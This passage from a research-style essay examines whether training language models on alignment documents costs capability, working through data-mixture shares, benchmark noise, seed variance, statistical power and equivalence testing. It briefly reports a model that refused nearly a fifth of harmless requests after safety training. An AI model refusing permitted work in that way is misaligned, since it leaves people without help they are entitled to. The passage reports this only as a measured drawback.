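Even the 5.5 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues used in their main treatment would be only 0.09% of such a run. Their 1% share was realistic for a corpus of 500 billion tokens, but nobody knows whether a developer with ten or fifty times as much data should keep the share or the number of tokens constant. If a model needs to see a pattern only a certain number of times, the share can shrink as the corpus grows. If the effect depends on how much alignment text there is relative to everything else the model learns about AI systems, the share may have to stay the same.

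Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives some idea of what commercial mixtures contain. It describes an openly released model with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. English web text made up 35.0% of the mixture, code 35.5%, science and mathematics 23.9%, text in other languages 5.0% and everything else 0.65%. The breakdown has no category for alignment text. Any such text in the last category would total at most 155 billion tokens, but the other categories could also contain some, so the report sets no firm upper limit.

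Reflection AI outlines safety measures at the start and end of training. It filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, then relied on safety fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Its failure to comply with nearly a fifth of harmless requests suggests that safety training after pretraining has drawbacks too.

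A 1% share of Beam's pretraining would be 238 billion tokens. Much of what it displaced would be repeated text, because the model went through its code 2.3 times on average and its science and mathematics text 2.1 times. To decide whether a change to the mixture is an improvement, Reflection AI trains a series of models of increasing size and estimates how much compute the old recipe would need to reach the new recipe's loss. The researchers found that they could not distinguish a difference from noise unless it exceeded 5%. If 1% of the tokens taught the model nothing, the difference would be about 1%, so this procedure would not detect it.

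The report gives a more detailed mixture for a late stage, the second part of midtraining, which taught Beam to handle very long documents. Of the text, 50% was naturally long material such as books and code repositories, 15% was synthetic long-text exercises and 35% was replay from earlier stages. The company chose these weights by a grid search, after finding that better performance on long documents often came with worse scores elsewhere. This shows that developers already accept some capability losses in a late stage to gain something they want more. The mixture also puts a realistic replay share at about a third, between the half that Baines and colleagues used and the zero in the OpenAI experiment.

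Kutasov and colleagues provide the clearest public confirmation that a leading developer trains its products on alignment documents. They give the sizes of some experimental sets of stories, but they don't say how many tokens of alignment documents any production model was trained on, what share of the training stage those documents made up, or how much replay was used. The OpenAI post describes an experiment that imitates a production pipeline, so we can't infer from its 340 million tokens what the company uses to train its products.

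Public evidence therefore supports only a rough range. Late stages with tens of millions to a billion alignment tokens are plausible, because researchers at two large developers have worked with quantities in that range and have not described them as unusual. For pretraining, experiments make shares of up to about 1% a reasonable assumption, but none of these developers' reports confirms it. To settle the matter, a developer would have to publish the number of alignment tokens in each stage, how many times the model trained on them, the rest of the mixture, and the capability scores of a matched model trained without those tokens.

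## Whether the experiments could detect a small tax

Tice and colleagues call the safety tax of their alignment documents "minimal", and Minder and colleagues report that their reflections generally preserved capabilities. Both groups compared single training runs. A benchmark score from a single run depends partly on which questions the test contains, how the prompt presents them, the random seed and order of documents in pretraining, and chance events in post-training. A small but real tax may be impossible to distinguish from this variation.

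### The sample of questions

A benchmark is a sample of all the questions its designers could have written. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the typical error from this sampling, called the standard error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

PIQA has 1,838 questions, so a score of 66% has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The table shows this calculation for Tice and colleagues' ordinary model and the one trained with aligned documents throughout.

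| Test | Questions | Fall in score | Standard error of the difference | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 1,838 | 11 points | 1.6 points | 6.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 5 points | 1.8 points | 2.7 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 2 points | 0.6 points | 3.4 |

Chance in the sampling of questions cannot explain the fall on PIQA, and it probably doesn't explain the other two falls. But PIQA has far too few questions to reveal a tax of one point.

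The calculation treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions. A paired comparison is usually more sensitive because it uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If these make up a share $q$ of the test, the smallest difference that the comparison would find 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

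$$2.8 \sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}$$

according to *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026). This is the minimum detectable effect. Smaller differences can still show up, but a study will miss them more often.

Even models that differ only in their random seed disagree on many questions. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Agreement between individual answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), settled at about 0.5. At that level, two models would disagree on about a quarter of PIQA's two-option questions. The minimum detectable effect would then be 3.3 points, and detecting a one-point tax would take nearly 20,000 questions.

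When a model samples its answers at random, it may answer the same question differently each time, which adds another source of error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this error from the error due to the choice of questions and finds that pairing can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller. Sampling more answers per question also helps. It lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5% in an example by Miller cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

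### The format of the prompt

Tice and colleagues asked each misalignment question in eight versions, using four wordings, each with the answers in both orders. The error bars on their misalignment rates are standard errors across these versions, so they don't include variation between training runs. For each capability test, the researchers chose the temperature and worked examples that suited the models as a group, and used the same settings for every model.

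Using the same settings is fair only if the mixtures don't change how well a model handles the format. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. On MMLU, the models averaged 25.9%, barely above guessing, when they had to choose a letter from A to D. The same models averaged 37.5% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead, so the format alone changed the score by more than 11 points. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the ability to answer by letter appeared suddenly after around 800 billion tokens.

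### Seeds, data order and post-training

Madaan and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in the random starting values of their parameters. The standard deviation between runs was 0.4 points on PIQA and GSM8K, 0.6 on MMLU and 1.1 on HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems. The data order was the same in every run, so these figures don't include any variation that changing it would cause.

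In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) varied both, training ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting values and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks whose scores varied most across either set of models also varied most between the last checkpoints (saved copies) of a single run. A developer with only one run can therefore use its final checkpoints to roughly estimate the noise, and average their scores to reduce it.

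Studies disagree about how stable pretraining is. Tice and colleagues cite van der Wal and colleagues as evidence that it is surprisingly stable across seeds. That study reports consistent results, but its largest model is about a seventeenth the size of Tice and colleagues' model. Two of its fifty runs, both among the ten largest models, were outliers with sudden spikes in training loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large variation in accuracy across eight seeds for 1.3-billion-parameter models, even with a fixed data order.

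Averages over several tests tend to vary less than individual tests. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the standard deviation of a benchmark average was 0.26 points across three training seeds in one configuration, and at most 0.56 points when the researchers repeated the random selection of training documents. Half a point is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for the standard deviation of an average in a study of mixtures. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a change to the training of a 3-billion-parameter model shifted its score on one grammar test by −0.3 to +0.9 points across three seeds, so researchers using only one seed could have reported either a loss or a gain.

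Post-training also adds variation. *PRISM* (2026) repeated post-training three times from the same checkpoint. Most standard deviations on single tests were below 0.6 points, although one reached 1.94. The benchmark average varied by at most 0.20. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found much more variation on a single test of 1,000 questions, where changing the fine-tuning seed caused about twice as much variation as question sampling. Small fine-tuning experiments may therefore need repeated runs as much as pretraining experiments do.

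### Explaining the 11-point fall on PIQA

Differences in starting values are unlikely to explain the fall. With a standard deviation of 0.4 points per run, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.6, so an 11-point fall would be very unlikely to happen by chance unless one run was an outlier. Data order in pretraining probably doesn't explain it either, since the midtraining-only model started from the ordinary model's checkpoint and still lost 8 points.

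The conversation format, which Minder and colleagues avoided on this test, is a better candidate. Madaan and colleagues' models scored 77% on PIQA after 210 billion tokens, whereas Tice and colleagues' ordinary model scored only 66% after 550 billion tokens and post-training. The corpora differ, but a gap that large suggests the conversation format lowered the scores of all of Tice and colleagues' models, perhaps by different amounts.

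Researchers could test whether the conversation format caused the fall in PIQA scores without training anything, because Tice and colleagues released their models. They would rerun PIQA without that format on the models from before and after post-training, and compare the probabilities the models assign to the full text of each answer. If the fall disappeared, the format would be the cause. If the fall appeared only after post-training, they could repeat post-training on the same base models with several seeds. Each repeat of the main fine-tuning stage would use about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of what each model had been trained on before that stage.

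If the base model also scored lower, the next step would be to look for a loss spike and then repeat pretraining with another data order. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) offers a design for separating causes like these. It trained agents on three independent draws of data, with eight seeds each, and calculated how much of the variation came from each source. Using subsamples of one batch instead of independent draws halved the apparent variation. In a study of alignment text, a new draw would mean generating new documents, not just reshuffling the old ones.

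### How many runs a small tax needs

Suppose scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a tax of $\delta$ points. The number of runs they need for each mixture is approximately

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\, \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The table uses Tice and colleagues' figure of roughly 20,000 H100 GPU-hours per run and counts both the treated model and its control.

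| Standard deviation between runs | Tax to detect | Runs per mixture | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1 point | 4 | 160,000 |
| 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 16 | 640,000 |
| 1 point | 1 point | 16 | 640,000 |
| 1 point | 0.5 points | 63 | 2.5 million |

These numbers are slightly too low for small experiments. Researchers who have to estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs would need five or six runs per mixture rather than four.

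Tice and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt the half-point assumption. Including aligned documents throughout training lowered the benchmark average by 4.6 points on the ordinary corpus and 1.1 on the filtered one. If each run varied by half a point, chance would typically make these two effects differ by about 1 point, but they differ by 3.5. Either filtering changes the documents' effect on the benchmark average, or the noise in this experiment is well above half a point.

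The experiments could need fewer runs if each treated model were paired with a control that had the same initial weights and document order, as the early-reflection model of Minder and colleagues was. If the scores within a pair have correlation $r$, the number of runs needed is multiplied by $1-r$. Nobody has measured $r$ for alignment text, and it may be small if slight changes in the data soon make two runs diverge from each other.

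Late insertion requires much less computation. Midtraining made up about 9% of Tice and colleagues' tokens, or roughly 1,800 GPU-hours per run. Sixteen runs with aligned documents and sixteen without would take about 58,000 GPU-hours before post-training, which is less than three full runs would take. The result would apply only to the pretrained model that all the runs started from, but this would be the least compute-intensive way to find or rule out a half-point tax.

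### No significant difference and no tax

With one run per mixture and a standard deviation of half a point, a real tax of 1 point would produce a significant result only 29% of the time. Only measured differences of about 1.4 points or more would be significant, so a study that detected the tax would overestimate it.

Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Studies of model compression have the same problem when they claim that a smaller model is "near-lossless", and *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that such comparisons are routinely too small. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) recommends an equivalence test instead. Researchers first declare a margin $m$, the largest difference they would ignore. They then test whether the data rule out a loss of $m$ or more and a gain of $m$ or more, each at the 5% level. They claim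 equivalence if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-m$ and $m$.

Suppose five runs per mixture show an average loss of 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs. The 90% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 0.3 points to a loss of about 0.9. The researchers could claim equivalence within 1 point but not within 0.5. An ordinary significance test would show only that the difference was not significant, as it would for a much noisier experiment.

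If there is no tax, an equivalence test needs about 5 runs per mixture for a margin of 1 point and about 18 for a margin of half a point, again assuming a standard deviation of half a point. A developer who would welcome a gain can drop the test for gains, which reduces these numbers to about 4 and 13.

Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares several ways of routing text through a model and tests ten pairs of them for equivalence in loss. Five pairs passed with a margin of 0.02, and all ten passed with a margin of 0.03, so anyone free to choose the margin afterwards could have reported either result. The paper also included a design whose loss was 0.033 lower, and the test correctly identified it as different. A study of alignment text could include a similar check, for example a mixture with half its mathematics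 removed, to show that its tests can detect a drop in capability.

If an experiment set no margin in advance, researchers can still calculate the smallest loss that its data rule out, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for its own measure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that this gives only a bound and does not establish equivalence. If runs vary by half a point, one run per mixture rules out taxes more than about 1.2 points above the measured loss. On that assumption, the 0.1-point average rise that Maini and colleagues measured is compatible with a tax of up to about 1.1 points, and the 0.8-point fall in *Beyond Safe Data* is compatible with anything from a small gain to a tax of about 2 points.

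### Held-out loss and benchmark accuracy

Accuracy discards information, because a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 49% may get the same mark as one that gives it 1%. Heineman and colleagues compared accuracy with bits-per-byte, which is based on the probability of the correct answer and which Olmo 3's developers used in small experiments. They took models that Magnusson and colleagues had trained on 25 corpora and calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each test, which is the gap between the best and worst corpus divided by the variation between final checkpoints. They also counted how often models with 150 million parameters ranked a pair of corpora in the same order as models with 1 billion.

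| Test | Signal-to-noise, accuracy | Signal-to-noise, bits-per-byte | Correct rankings, accuracy | Correct rankings, bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

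The new measure helps most in mathematics and programming, where small models rarely get a whole answer right. Ranking corpora by the small models' accuracy on the two mathematics tests was about as reliable as chance. The new measure barely helps on PIQA.

Held-out loss on each kind of text is also a sensitive detector, but it would miss displacement spread evenly over the mixture. The loss law predicts a rise of about 0.0006 nats when the model learns nothing from 1% of the tokens. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, changing the seed alone changed the loss by 0.003 in one configuration and 0.013 in another. With a standard deviation of 0.002 nats between runs, detecting a rise of 0.0006 would take about 175 runs per mixture. If all the displaced tokens came from mathematics, mathematics loss would rise by 0.014 nats on the earlier estimate, which one or two runs could detect. Interference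 as large as Liu and colleagues measured, 0.024 nats or more, would be just as easy to detect.

Held-out loss is more informative before post-training, because post-training changes the style of a model's text and can raise its loss on web pages without making it less capable. *Physics of Language Models* warns that perplexity alone is an unreliable indicator of capability. The most sensible approach is to measure held-out loss separately on each source to detect a small change, and to run benchmarks after post-training to find out whether the change matters to users.

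### Why an estimated frontier looks too good

Researchers choose the points on an estimated frontier because they scored well, and some scored well by luck. Suppose ten mixtures have the same capability and the measurement error is half a point. The highest-scoring one will on average appear about 0.8 points better than it is. Safety scores are inflated in the same way, so the estimated frontier lies beyond the true one on both axes.

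Noise can also create the appearance of a trade-off. If the ten mixtures are equally safe as well, and the errors in capability and safety are independent, the expected number that no other mixture dominates is

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{10} \approx 2.9$$

On a graph, these three or so mixtures would form a neat curve, with capability falling as safety rose, even though all ten mixtures were identical.

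*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found a similar problem with tests of sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret the internal activity of models. On 9 of 34 measures, a different variant came first with each of three training seeds. For mixtures, the remedy is to retrain models on the ones that scored best, using new seeds, and report only the new scores. The mixtures were chosen by their first scores, so including those scores in an average would keep some of the bias.

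Fitting a formula to many mixtures reduces noise, but how much depends on which mixtures are used. Mao and Du calculated that the average variance of their formula's predictions was about thirteen times as high with random mixtures as with mixtures chosen for the purpose. Their efficient design gave most sources shares of 0%, 50% or 100%. Those shares would be useless for testing alignment text, which realistically makes up around 1% of a mixture. At realistic shares, the effects of alignment text are smaller and harder to separate from noise.

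Safety scores are most reliable when the effect is large. The fall from 34% to 9% that Tice and colleagues measured on 2,671 questions is about 23 times the standard error from question sampling, so an experiment that cannot detect a one-point tax can easily detect this benefit. Models that are already fairly safe are much harder to compare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time and a change that halves this rate. HarmBench, a common test with 400 prompts, would detect the improvement only 18.7% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would require about 3,700 prompts per model. At such low rates, researchers could mistake a worthwhile safety gain for noise as easily as they could a small tax.

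### Tests that would show lost code or mathematics

A developer who reduces the share of code or mathematics in the mixture needs tests whose scores depend on that data. Accuracy on GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval or MBPP is useful only for models that can solve a fair share of the problems. The ten models of Madaan and colleagues averaged 4.1% on GSM8K and 1.5% on MATH, so even a model that lost all its mathematical ability could fall by only a few points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, which gives it a standard error of 3.9 points at a score of 50%. Bits-per-byte on correct solutions would detect small losses better in both subjects.

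Tice and colleagues used GSM8K but no programming test. Their base corpus was web text with no separate code or mathematics, so even a programming test would not have measured the effect of displacing code. Maini and colleagues also used GSM8K but no programming test, and their models answered only 5% to 8% of the GSM8K questions correctly. O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU and tests of common sense and reading comprehension, which are weak measures of programming ability.

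The Anthropic experiment on filtering weapons text is an exception, since it measured both code and mathematics. OpenAI tested its midtrained models on competitive programming, but only after reinforcement learning had trained the same skill. Neither experiment took tokens from code or mathematics to make room for alignment text. To measure that tax, researchers would start from a mixture with substantial shares of both. They would replace the same number of tokens with alignment text in each of three runs, taking them from code in one, mathematics in another and web text in the third, and measure the loss on each source before post-training.
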